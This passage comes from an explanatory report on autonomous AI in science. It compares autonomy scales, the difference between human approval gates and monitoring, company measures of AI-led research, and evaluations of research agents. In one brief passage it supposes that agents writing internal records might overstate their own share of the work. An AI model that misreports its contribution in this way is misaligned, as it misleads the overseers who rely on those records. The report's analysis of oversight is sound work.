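Up to this point, Robin's work is a search for a drug that raises a measured score, with an LLM in place of Eve's formula. The LLM let Robin draw candidates from the whole literature, while Eve could only pick from the compounds in its store. Robin also proposed an experiment to find out why the first drug worked. Researchers measured which genes the treated cells had switched on, and Robin's analysis singled out ABCA1, which encodes a pump that moves fats out of cells.

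A rise in the activity of the ABCA1 gene suggests that ripasudil may work through it, but doesn't prove this, because the drug could change ABCA1 and the clearing of debris separately. If the drug does work through ABCA1, it should stop working in cells without a functioning copy of the gene. Results in cultured cells also don't show that ripasudil would preserve anyone's sight.

Robin's results influenced its next proposals, but the loop was not closed because people had to decide whether to carry out the proposed laboratory work. They could notice a contaminated plate or refuse a poor experiment, so any success depended on their judgement as well as Robin's.

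### Who decided what

In the table, "machine" means that the software made the decision during the work, whether or not it decided well. People built all five systems and set the limits they operated within.

| Step | Adam | A-Lab | The AI Scientist | Co-Scientist | Robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | People: which genes encode the orphan enzymes | People: rules for selecting target compounds | People set the theme; machine chose the topic | People: the research goal | People: the disease |
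| Form hypotheses | Machine, all of one form | Machine proposed recipes, not explanations | Machine; people filtered the ideas | Machine proposed and ranked | Machine |
| Design the test | Machine, in a format set by people | Machine, from a fixed set of operations | Machine | People, with suggestions from the machine | Machine proposed; people settled the practical details |
| Run the test | Machine | Machine | Machine; people checked the code before submission | People | People |
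| Interpret the result | Machine; people checked some results directly | Machine; people later reanalysed every pattern | Machine; people judged which papers to submit | People | Machine analysed the data that people returned |
| Revise | Machine changed the probabilities of its hypotheses | Machine changed the recipe | Machine changed its code and plans | Machine revised ideas after debate; people revised them after experiments | Machine proposed the next round; people decided whether to run it |
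| Main aim | Test an explanation | Optimise yield | Either, depending on the idea | Propose drugs or explanations for people to test | Find a better drug, then suggest why it works |

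## How can systems be graded by how much human oversight they need?

The question of who decided what in A-Lab or Robin has a separate answer for each step of the research loop. An autonomy scale reduces those answers to one number, so that people can compare a robot that bakes powders with a program that writes papers. But a system can need people in two ways. It may be unable to continue until someone approves the next step, or it may finish on its own but produce results that nobody should rely on until someone has checked them. Much of the disagreement between scales comes from which of these needs they measure.

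### Four ways to number the levels

King's scale grades how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: no scientific autonomy | Only the calculations, searches or transformations that someone explicitly requests | Form the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: task | One bounded scientific task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, supply the inputs, interpret the result |
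| 2: workflow | Several linked tasks, which may include proposing hypotheses or experiments | Intervene repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments, analyses the results and updates a model | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms its own subsidiary questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions | Set broad goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
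| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and creates new concepts and methods | Nothing within the discovery process |

Zheng and colleagues grade LLM systems on three levels, based on both the person's role and the scope of the task. An LLM as Tool does an explicitly defined task that a person assigns. An LLM as Analyst works towards a goal, while people define the problem and validate the output. An LLM as Scientist works on open-ended problems with minimal human intervention. Role and scope usually change together, but they don't have to. An agent exploring an open-ended question might still need permission before every experiment, so it wouldn't clearly fit any of the three levels.

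Takahashi's *Levels of Autonomy in Science Automation* takes the idea from self-driving cars. The Society of Automotive Engineers grades cars from 0, where a person does all the driving, to 5, where a person only names the destination. Takahashi's scale for science runs from 0 to 6, and the levels differ in what people still have to supply.

| Level | What people supply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program to run | Classifying images with a neural network |
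| 1 | A search space and a scoring rule, for a search inside the computer | Go programs, DENDRAL |
| 2 | A search space and a scoring rule, where each score requires an experiment | A University of Liverpool robot that ran 700 experiments in seven days to find a better photocatalyst |
| 3 | The form that hypotheses take, and a measure of what a result is worth | A 2019 system from King's group that improves a model of yeast |
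| 4 | The subject, and a measure of what a result is worth | The AI Scientist, within a narrow part of machine learning |
| 5 | A research purpose | None yet |
| 6 | Nothing | None yet |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for scientific reasoning. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers could have adjusted the numbers in their model of the solar system. Instead, they changed the form of the model by adding an unseen planet, and observers then found Neptune. Adam belongs at level 3 because all its hypotheses linked a gene to an enzyme, so it could not have made a similar change.

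A system's level on Takahashi's scale doesn't depend on how well it performs or how hard its problem is. Level 6 could include both a superintelligence and an artificial cell that learns by trial and error how to survive. This differs from the self-driving car scale it is modeled on, where a car's level also depends on the range of roads it can handle.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, grades AI agents in general on five levels, each defined by the user's role. Suppose the microbiologist asks an agent why her strain survives the drug.

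1. As an operator, she plans the work and calls on the agent for single jobs, such as summarising a paper.
2. As a collaborator, she divides the work with the agent and can take over any part of its share.
3. As a consultant, she comments on the agent's plan and answers its questions, but may have no way to take over.
4. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or wants to do something consequential, such as ordering a chemical.
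5. As an observer, she can read the log and press an emergency stop.

The model and its tools could be identical in all five cases. The essay therefore treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a mediocre one can have a lot if its task is simple.

### The ladder for molecular agents

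*Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades agents that use an LLM to design, analyse or make molecules. An agent's grade depends on the outermost feedback loop it can reliably complete with no mandatory human gate inside it. A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue without that human decision. There are three loops, and each presupposes the one before.

- In the computational loop, the agent uses evidence from a tool or its environment to change something that matters scientifically, such as a candidate molecule, a hypothesis, a plan, the choice of tool or the decision to stop. Running a fixed sequence of programs does not count, and neither does correcting a syntax error.
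- In the physical loop, the agent also designs or adapts a physical experiment, carries it out and uses what happens. It might recover from a fault, reinterpret the sample or decide that the work is finished.
- In the scientific-agenda loop, the agent also uses accumulated evidence to form new questions, choose between them and pursue them, including by moving from one kind of research to another.

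For each loop d, the ladder has an indicator that is either 1 or 0:

C_d(A, τ) = 1 if agent A completes loop d in episode τ and H_d(τ) = 0; otherwise C_d(A, τ) = 0

An episode, τ, is one run of the workflow, and H_d(τ) is the number of mandatory human gates inside the loop. The level is one plus the number of loops closed:

L(A, τ) = 1 + C_comp(A, τ) + C_phys(A, τ) + C_sci(A, τ)

An agent that closes no loop is at L1. Li and colleagues put CACTUS at this level because it runs a predefined sequence of chemistry tools. ChemCrow is at L2 because it closes the computational loop by changing its approach in response to what its tools return.

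Coscientist, a chemistry agent unrelated to Google's Co-Scientist, is at L3. In one task it used light-absorption spectra to identify something about its samples that it had not been told. In another it consulted the hardware documentation, fixed an invalid instruction and completed the experiment. Neither task needed a second experiment. Li and colleagues use the term "iterative L3" when a measurement determines the next experiment, as in LLM-RDF, which picks new reaction conditions based on the yields it has measured. They found no system at L4.

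The definitions require C_sci ≤ C_phys ≤ C_comp, so an agent that never runs physical experiments cannot rise above L2, even in fields that don't need them. A program that chose its own mathematical questions, proved theorems and changed direction based on its results would have C_comp = 1 and C_phys = 0, which forces C_sci to 0 and the level to 2. Li and colleagues reason that an agent must be able to manage the experiments its agenda requires before it can set that agenda, which makes sense in chemistry but much less in mathematics or machine learning.

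One successful episode is also thin evidence about a system. Li and colleagues therefore define a second level for a whole domain D, meaning a stated set of tasks, tools, instruments and safety limits:

L_D(A) = the highest level ℓ for which Pr[L(A, τ) ≥ ℓ] ≥ ρ, with episodes τ drawn from D

Here ρ is a reliability threshold that whoever applies the formula must choose in advance. Suppose an agent runs 100 episodes, reaches at least L2 in 95 and reaches L3 in 80. The agent is L2 if ρ is 0.9 and L3 if ρ is 0.75. In their own comparison, Li and colleagues graded each system by the strongest loop it had demonstrated in its published evaluation. This is understandable, because few papers report enough runs to estimate a rate, but it means that an L3 grade in their comparison shows that a system has reached L3, not how often it can.

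### Approval and monitoring

AutoLabs writes procedures for laboratory equipment and corrects its own mistakes. A person has to verify the procedure before the equipment runs. This check is one mandatory gate inside the physical loop, so H_phys = 1, C_phys = 0, and the level is 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.

Now suppose the laboratory removes the verification step and instead has a technician watch the robot, ready to stop it. H_phys is now 0, even if the technician is as skilled and attentive as the person who used to verify the procedures. If the system also uses what happens in the experiment, it rises to L3.

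If the technician steps away, a system with a gate stops there until they return, while a monitored system keeps running, even when something is going wrong that the technician would have noticed. Monitoring doesn't change the grade because the system can complete the loop without it. For the same reason, Li and colleagues do not count setting the initial limits or inspecting the results afterwards toward the grade.

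The rule is easy to apply to a system like AutoLabs, but it depends on what counts as "ordinary" work. A laboratory might require a person's approval for any use of a toxic reagent. That approval is plainly a mandatory gate if the agent needs such a reagent every day, but it looks more like an emergency stop if the agent needs one twice a year, and graders could reasonably disagree about the second case.

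The Knight Institute's levels also separate approval from observation, but a single approval gate lowers a system's level much less there. An agent that has to ask for approval can still be at level 4 of 5, while AutoLabs drops to the second of four levels. This is because *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades the user's overall involvement, and an approver is involved very little. The paper also argues that the step from level 4 to level 5 may matter little for safety in some cases. For example, an agent that can earn money by itself and one that can do so after a simple approval carry similar risks. A gate protects people only if someone uses it to refuse things, and H_phys is 1 even if the person approves every procedure without reading it.

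### Five systems on two scales

Li and colleagues wrote their ladder for LLM-based agents but also apply it to self-driving laboratories, and they put A-Lab at L3. The other grades below come from applying the published definitions to how each system works.

| System | King's scale | Molecular ladder | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | 0 or 1 | L1 | It returns a prediction, and people decide what follows |
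| PaperQA2, a literature model | 1 | L1 or L2 | It changes its searches in response to what it finds |
| Anomaly detector for stored images | 0 or 1 | L1 | It returns a score, and people investigate |
| Robin | 2 | Probably L2 | People decide on the experiments and carry them out |
| A-Lab | 3 | L3, iterative | Measured results determine the next recipe |

AlphaFold fits two of King's definitions equally well. Predicting a structure is an explicitly requested calculation, which is level 0, and also one bounded scientific task, which is level 1. The column for people does not settle the level, because a biologist who uses AlphaFold both forms the hypotheses and interprets the result. The definitions overlap elsewhere too, with "searches" under level 0 and retrieving literature under level 1. Separating the levels by difficulty, and so placing AlphaFold at level 1 because no ordinary program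 could do what it does, would bring capability into a scale that is supposed to leave it out. Takahashi's treatment of image classification suggests that AlphaFold belongs at level 0. The ladder avoids the problem by having no level 0, and Li and colleagues say that a highly accurate molecular predictor may remain at L1, since it neither chooses nor carries out the next action.

The literature model is harder to place on the ladder than on King's scale, where answering a question from papers is one bounded task however the software does it. PaperQA2 chooses each search based on the results of the last one and decides when to write the answer. If those choices are consequential scientific decisions, it closes the computational loop and is L2, like ChemCrow; if they are only steps in retrieving information, it is L1. Li and colleagues rule out agents that merely complete a task by alternating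 between reasoning and tool calls, which points to L1, but "consequential" isn't defined precisely enough to settle the question. OpenScholar is more clearly L1 because it follows a mostly fixed sequence of steps. Zheng and colleagues classify PaperQA, the predecessor of PaperQA2, as Tool.

An anomaly detector that scores stored images is in the same position as AlphaFold, but connecting a similar network to the microscope can raise the grade sharply. The event-driven microscope speeds up without human approval when its network detects a dividing mitochondrion. If this counts as adapting an experiment in response to a measurement, the microscope closes the physical loop and is L3, but if it counts as carrying out a fixed rule, the microscope is L1. It cannot be L2, because the only evidence it acts on comes from the experiment it controls. King's scale doesn't fit the microscope well either,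 because the microscope acts without approval, as at level 3, but does not update a model.

Robin closely matches King's level 2, since it proposes hypotheses and experiments while people approve the work and carry results back and forth. On the ladder, Robin leaves the physical loop open because it doesn't control the laboratory work. Whether it closes the computational loop is less certain. For systems that control no physical experiments, Li and colleagues accept only evidence from a digital or simulated environment. Robin's most important evidence came from cultured cells but reached it as a data file. Robin is L2 if that file counts as digital evidence, or if its literature searches changed its hypotheses without human intervention.

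The matching 2s are partly a coincidence, because King's level 2 is for systems for which people repeatedly make selections, give approvals or supply information, while the ladder's L2 is for systems that complete a computational loop without any required human decision. An agent that ran and interpreted its own machine-learning experiments without approvals would still be L2, but it could reach King's level 3, because his account of AI scientists allows computational experiments.

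A-Lab is the only case that has a clear grade on both scales, and the two grades agree. Even so, the grade is easy to misread. It reflects the fact that A-Lab had a loop that ran without waiting for human approval, but it doesn't account for how few of A-Lab's successes depended on its measurements or how much checking people did afterward.

### The AI Scientist on three other scales

Grades vary much more for The AI Scientist, which goes from an idea in machine learning to a finished paper. Takahashi puts it at level 4 of 6 within its narrow field, and Zheng and colleagues include it in their top level, Scientist. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey with a scale from L0 to L4, puts it only at L2, the level for work that AI executes and people verify.

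These authors broadly agree about what the system does. Takahashi asks what form its hypotheses can take, and the form is open because the system writes them in ordinary language. Zheng and colleagues look at how much of the research process it covers. *AutoResearch AI* examines whether the system's output can be accepted without routine checking, and argues that people still have to judge whether its methods, results and manuscripts are valid.

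Checking of that kind is the second sort of need, where the system can finish without people but its results can't be trusted without them. This need matters more than the first to anyone deciding whether to believe a paper, but a scale that counts it also measures reliability. If a new LLM made The AI Scientist's papers dependable, the system's grade in *AutoResearch AI* could rise even though it ran exactly as before, while its grade on the molecular ladder would stay the same.

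Robin also has conflicting grades, but for a different reason. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists it at level 3 of 4, for systems that conduct the whole discovery cycle with minimal human intervention. That cycle includes carrying out the experiments, but Robin carried out none, and King names the lack of a fully automated physical loop as Robin's main limitation. Robin seems to have received level 3 for proposing a new use for a drug, an achievement that doesn't show how autonomous it is.

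### What one number hides

The microscope shows most clearly why a single number is a weak grade. On one fair reading of the ladder, it is L3, a level above Robin, although all it does on its own is change how fast it takes pictures.

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes recording a profile instead. It splits laboratory work into six decisions that a person can delegate, and treats the scientific objective as something people supply. Here is how the microscope and Robin compare.

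| Decision | Event-driven microscope | Robin |
|---|---|---|
| Access: bring the sample to the instrument | People | People |
| Prepare: put the sample into the required condition | People | People |
| Select: choose the next experiment | People | Robin proposes, and a person must agree |
| Acquire: choose how and when to measure | The microscope, with no gate | People |
| Interpret: turn the signal into a statement about the sample | People, with the network scoring each frame | Robin, from data that people return |
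| Confirm: test the claim again | People | People |

Neither system is simply more autonomous than the other, because the microscope fully controls one decision that Robin leaves to people, while Robin contributes to two that the biologists at the microscope make themselves. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes the decisions as "a dependency graph, not an automation ladder". For example, a scripted robot can prepare and measure samples while people choose the experiments, or an optimisation program can choose the experiments while a person does the pipetting. A laboratory can hand over these jobs in either order, so ranking one arrangement above the other requires deciding which job matters more.

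A profile can also show where a result is weak. The same review distinguishes three kinds of closure: operational (the experiment carried out was the intended one), epistemic (the result changed a belief or the next experiment), and evidential (the record supports the claim). A-Lab's robots generally followed its recipes, and its measurements changed later recipes, but its records did not support the claim that it had made new materials. An L3 grade reflects the feedback from measurement to recipe but not the problem with the claim.

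Li and colleagues partly anticipate the objection. They suggest reporting the level together with the share of consequential decisions that are mandatory gates:

R_H = N_gate / N_decision

If a system like AutoLabs makes 20 consequential decisions and stops once for approval, R_H is 0.05. If a similar system stops five times, all during the laboratory work, R_H is 0.25. Both systems are L2, so the ratio captures a difference in oversight that the level does not. But it treats all approval gates alike, so approving a solvent delivery counts as much as deciding whether a result refutes the hypothesis. The ratio also depends on how finely the work is divided. If someone counts 40 smaller decisions instead of 20, it halves even though humans have the same control.

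There are still reasons to keep a single level. Profiles are hard to compare, and a laboratory that wants to ban unattended chemistry needs a line it can enforce. The ladder's physical loop provides one, since an L3 system can act on matter without waiting for permission. The microscope and A-Lab can both do this, so it doesn't matter for that purpose that they share a grade. A profile is better for judging how much of the science a system does, and it would be more useful if it recorded, for every decision, whether the work would stop without a person. The category "assisted" in *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* could describe either a required approval or occasional help.

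### Autonomy, capability, reliability and risk

King wants capability, generality, scale, reliability, scientific significance and risk reported separately from autonomy. A-Lab's autonomy entry would be level 3, which doesn't show how many of its targets it made, that it only heats inorganic powders, that people could not confirm every reported success or that critics deny any of the materials were new. The other entries would record these facts.

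Autonomy is harder to separate from capability in a test than in a definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a chosen score, it is at level 5. If it doesn't, a standby user gives approvals, then advice, then more direct help, until the agent reaches the score. The evaluator assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed. But an agent with a better model would need less help and receive a higher level, even if its designers had changed nothing about when it must ask. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, while the essay defines autonomy by how much user involvement the designers built in.

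Risk needs its own entry because autonomy and danger can vary separately. King points out that people may keep a highly capable system under close supervision for reasons of safety or law. Li and colleagues set a separate limit on the probability of an unsafe or invalid episode:

Pr[U(A, τ) = 1] ≤ δ

U is 1 when an episode is unsafe or invalid, and δ is the highest acceptable rate of such episodes. With δ at 0.01, a laboratory with one such episode in 1,000 runs would pass and a laboratory with one in 20 would fail, though both might be L3. The formula weights a spoiled sample and an explosion equally, so the severity of the possible harm also has to be reported.

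A system's risk depends partly on its autonomy, even when the two are reported separately. Suppose 2 per cent of the procedures that an agent writes contain a dangerous error, and a person who checks every procedure catches nine in ten of those. About two dangerous procedures in 1,000 then reach the equipment. If the laboratory removes the check, about 20 in 1,000 reach it, even though the agent is as reliable as before.

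## How much research do the newest general models carry out themselves?

An autonomy scale grades one system at a time. In September 2026, Anthropic (Claude) and OpenAI (GPT) instead published measurements of how much of the companies' own research their models were doing. The models are general-purpose LLMs, not designed for any one science. The research is mostly machine learning, so agents can run the experiments without a robot or a laboratory technician.

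### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic says Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates tasks on a scale devised by the research institute Epoch AI. The scale starts at AL0, where AI plays no part. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the top three levels.

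- AL3, "collaborates": the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4, "leads": the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: the AI identifies a problem, works out what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it, all without a person.

More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and AL3 alone accounted for roughly two thirds. Anthropic found no area of its R&D at AL5.

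The leader of a research project normally decides what to investigate, but at AL4 a person does that by writing the prompt. The prompt also determines how much the agent has to decide. If the microbiologist asked an agent to find out why her strain survives the drug, it would have to form hypotheses and design tests. She could instead ask it to compare growth on two sets of plates and write up the difference. The agent could complete most of that task, and so "lead" it, without forming a hypothesis. A percentage of work at AL4 can include both kinds of task.

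Anthropic compiled the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the tasks. About 30,000 agents run on its main internal platform at any one time, so people probably couldn't have rated everything by hand. But small errors by the rating model could change the result. Suppose Claude led 20 per cent of tasks and collaborated on the rest, and the model wrongly rated one in ten of the collaborative tasks as "leads" and one in twenty of the "leads" tasks as collaborative. The index would then show 0.95 × 20 + 0.10 × 80 = 27 per cent.

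A constant error of that size would not easily explain the rise since February, because it would probably have pushed February's figure well above 1 per cent too. An error that grew over the same months could explain part of the rise. For example, agents might now write more of the records that the rating model reads, and overstate their own share of the work. Someone outside the company would need to rate a sample of the same records to find out. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators with access comparable to that of its employees.

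### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a model.

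OpenAI measured success by having an AI classifier examine the tasks that researchers gave to agents, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. It counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, which probably favours work that is easy to check. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

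That share matters when reading a success rate. If agents attempted 100 such tasks, succeeded at 60 and had help with 33 of those, their success rate would be 60 per cent, but they would have managed only 27 tasks alone. The count also doesn't separate trivial help from scientific help, and neither does the ratio of gates to decisions on the molecular ladder. OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction, so the interventions are consistent with its claim. But they show that agents often needed that direction on tasks of one working day, while the definition extends to tasks of several days.

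OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens, the small units of text that an LLM produces. This is consistent with people setting the priorities, but token counts are a poor measure of who makes the decisions. A four-word instruction such as "Try the enzyme next" could redirect a month of work, while the code for one chart might run to hundreds of lines.

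According to the post, agents work 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets this as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours pursuing a bad idea adds a full day to the total. OpenAI is also cautious about its finding that each researcher is running more experiments, because the company's computing power has grown too.

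The evidence is strongest for the middle of the research loop, where agents write the code for a test, run the test and fix what breaks. OpenAI leaves it to people to choose the question and judge which results deserve more work.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps, but the answers are hard to use. In May, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and wording, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

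METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November. Scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and its estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. METR considers that share very uncertain, and warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

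In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence and noted that a gain for individuals is different from a gain for the whole company. For example, if AI made half of a project's work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time. The whole project would be only about 1.85 times as fast, because the unchanged half would take up nearly all the time.

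Most of the speed-up came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarises METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most useful. McCandlish accepts this drawback but says publishing the details would help other companies speed up.

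Even a precise measure of how much a model speeds up research would not show which decisions the model makes and which people make. A faster compiler, for example, also speeds up research without deciding what to study.

### Two research questions without human direction

Agents have become very good at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the CORE-Bench benchmark, in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they were scoring close to the maximum. But the original researchers had already chosen the question, the hypothesis and the experiment.

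In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left more of those choices to the agents. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ in kind from earlier data, for models that make predictions from tables.

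Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and open access to the web. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. People intervened three times: to work around a bug in the scaffold, to extend the deadline by a day, and to ask for a clearer rewrite of drafts they could hardly follow. Most of the project's collaborators had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

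Both papers failed. The personas paper scored 2 on a scale from 1 to 6, and the detection paper scored 1. The table shows what happened at each step of the research loop.

| Step | What the agents did | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question | Nothing, because people supplied it | |
| Form hypotheses | Proposed ideas similar to the authors' own first ones | Little at first, but later ideas were narrower and less interesting |
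| Design the test | Chose the data and methods | Relied on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets |
| Run the test | Ran everything, including checks on earlier results | Almost nothing |
| Interpret the result | Reported negative findings honestly | Drew general conclusions from a few failures |
| Revise | Dropped failed ideas and added caveats | Never went back and started again |

The detection agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it sought could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

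A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a negative result from one says little. Suppose an idea has an even chance of being right. If it is right, a small experiment will detect the effect 30 per cent of the time, and if it is wrong, the experiment will give a false positive 5 per cent of the time. After a negative result, Bayes' rule gives

P(right | negative) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 0.42

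The idea is still nearly as likely to be right as it was before the test. A careful researcher would run a larger test, but the agents tended to move on to a less ambitious idea. Because they had started with their most ambitious ideas, they ended up with their weakest.

The agents also made poor use of good advice. Each could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. In the detection run, the reviewer pointed out, much as Nguyen did, that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not show that no measure could work. The agent responded to such criticism by qualifying its claims, and finished with 59 per cent of its model budget unspent.

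Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent improved on the earlier result by finding a dataset with a real shift, but it made most of the same mistakes. One difference was that it overspent early and used up its budget in just over two days.

Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. Having to submit something may have led the agents to write up a negative result when a person might have admitted to having no paper. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The rejections were so clear that these limitations seem unlikely to explain them, but the tests don't cover the newest systems. Anthropic had deliberately limited the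 AI research abilities of Fable 5, its strongest model at the time, so the team could not test it properly. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate drew on three internal models better than any the public had seen.

The rejections are compatible with OpenAI's claim to have an intern, because the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mainly at the decisions that OpenAI's researchers still make. Those researchers define the tasks and step in when an agent goes wrong.

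### The enzyme system

Anthropic says Claude helped discover an enzyme system, and a research group in Copenhagen has described its own earlier work on the same system. The disagreement is about the hypothesis step. "Helped discover" could mean that Claude proposed what the enzymes do, that it picked them out of a large dataset, or that it analysed results for people who already had a good idea of the answer.

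Claude could still have made a real contribution even if the group had done earlier work. If the group had observations it couldn't explain and Claude supplied the explanation, Claude formed a hypothesis. But Claude's answer would be closer to a summary if it was given the group's existing explanation, or enough information to make that explanation obvious. The same doubt arose over Co-Scientist's explanation of how pieces of DNA spread between bacteria.

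A dated record of what the Copenhagen group knew, what Claude's prompts contained and what Claude produced that was in neither could show whether Claude formed the central hypothesis. Without one, the case does not establish that it did. The case is also poor evidence that Claude chose the question, since the group was already studying the system.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

There is less doubt about whether some of the results in OpenAI's collection of 722 mathematics manuscripts are correct, because some of the manuscripts come with formal proofs. In mathematics, a proof is the counterpart of an experiment. A formal proof states every step in a language that a computer can check, and the checking program accepts it only if each step follows from the ones before. Unlike the rankings in Co-Scientist's tournament, this check doesn't depend on how persuasive the manuscript is. A mathematician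 still needs to read the manuscripts that don't have a formal proof.

People also have to check that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that infinitely many pairs of primes, such as 11 and 13, differ by 2. Someone might try to express this as "for every number n, there are primes p and q larger than n that differ by at most 2". That version is easy to prove, because p and q can be the same prime. The program would correctly accept the proof, but the original conjecture would still be unproved.

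Formal checking is therefore good evidence that a system can find a correct proof, which is one demanding part of the loop. It doesn't show whether a mathematician supplied the problems or the model found its own, because the same proof would pass in either case. It also doesn't show who judged which results were interesting enough to publish.

The size of the collection is also hard to interpret without knowing how many problems the model attempted. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers for review and report only the acceptances. Likewise, 722 manuscripts would be stronger evidence of the model's ability if people or software had selected them from attempts at 1,000 problems than from attempts at 100,000.

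## Do AI scientists reason scientifically or only produce results?

A formal proof is valid however the model found it, but results outside mathematics rarely work that way. When a microbiologist concludes that her bacterial strain resists a drug by pumping it out, her conclusion covers cells she has never tested. The reason to believe it is how she reached it, including which explanations she ruled out. Most tests of scientific agents score only the outcome, such as whether the agent named the right molecule. Process evaluation means examining the steps the agent took to get there. An agent that guesses the strain uses a pump gets the same outcome score as one that tests for a pump, but only the second would have noticed if an enzyme had been breaking down the drug instead.

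### Eight kinds of task

Ríos-García and colleagues evaluated both outcome and process in more than 25,000 agent runs. They built tasks in eight domains and grouped them by the reasoning each requires.

| Kind of task | Domains | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Molecular simulation, building models of catalyst surfaces, predicting material properties with machine learning, operating an atomic force microscope | Carry out a known procedure correctly |
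| Strategic | Planning how to make a molecule | Search many possible routes within a budget |
| Hypothesis-driven | Finding a molecule's structure from its spectra, identifying the metal ions in a solution, working out a hidden circuit of resistors | Form hypotheses, choose tests that separate them, revise |

The ion task resembles the research loop most closely. The agent can add reagents, heat the solution or hold it in a flame, and software uses thermodynamic data to calculate what a chemist would see. The sample is small, so a wasted test leaves less material for later ones. The hardest version has 15 or more candidate ions, some of which react alike. The spectra task is the problem DENDRAL was built to solve.

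The team tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two scaffolds: ReAct, which has the model write out its reasoning alongside each tool request, and one that has it send requests in a fixed format. Agents came close to full marks on guided versions of the simulation and surface tasks. Even the best combination of model and scaffold scored below 60 per cent on the broadest versions of the ion and spectra tasks.

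### From a log to a graph

To study the process, the team turned the agents' logs, or traces, into graphs.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read each trace in short overlapping stretches and labelled the steps as hypothesis, test, evidence, judgement, update or commitment to an answer.
2. It then drew arrows between related steps. An arrow might run from a test to the evidence it produced, or from evidence to a hypothesis that it contradicts. Each label and arrow needed a supporting quotation, and software checked that the quotation was really in the trace.
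3. The researchers searched the graphs for set patterns. A hypothesis with no test attached is an untested claim. A piece of evidence with no arrow leading to any later judgement or hypothesis is evidence that the agent ignored.

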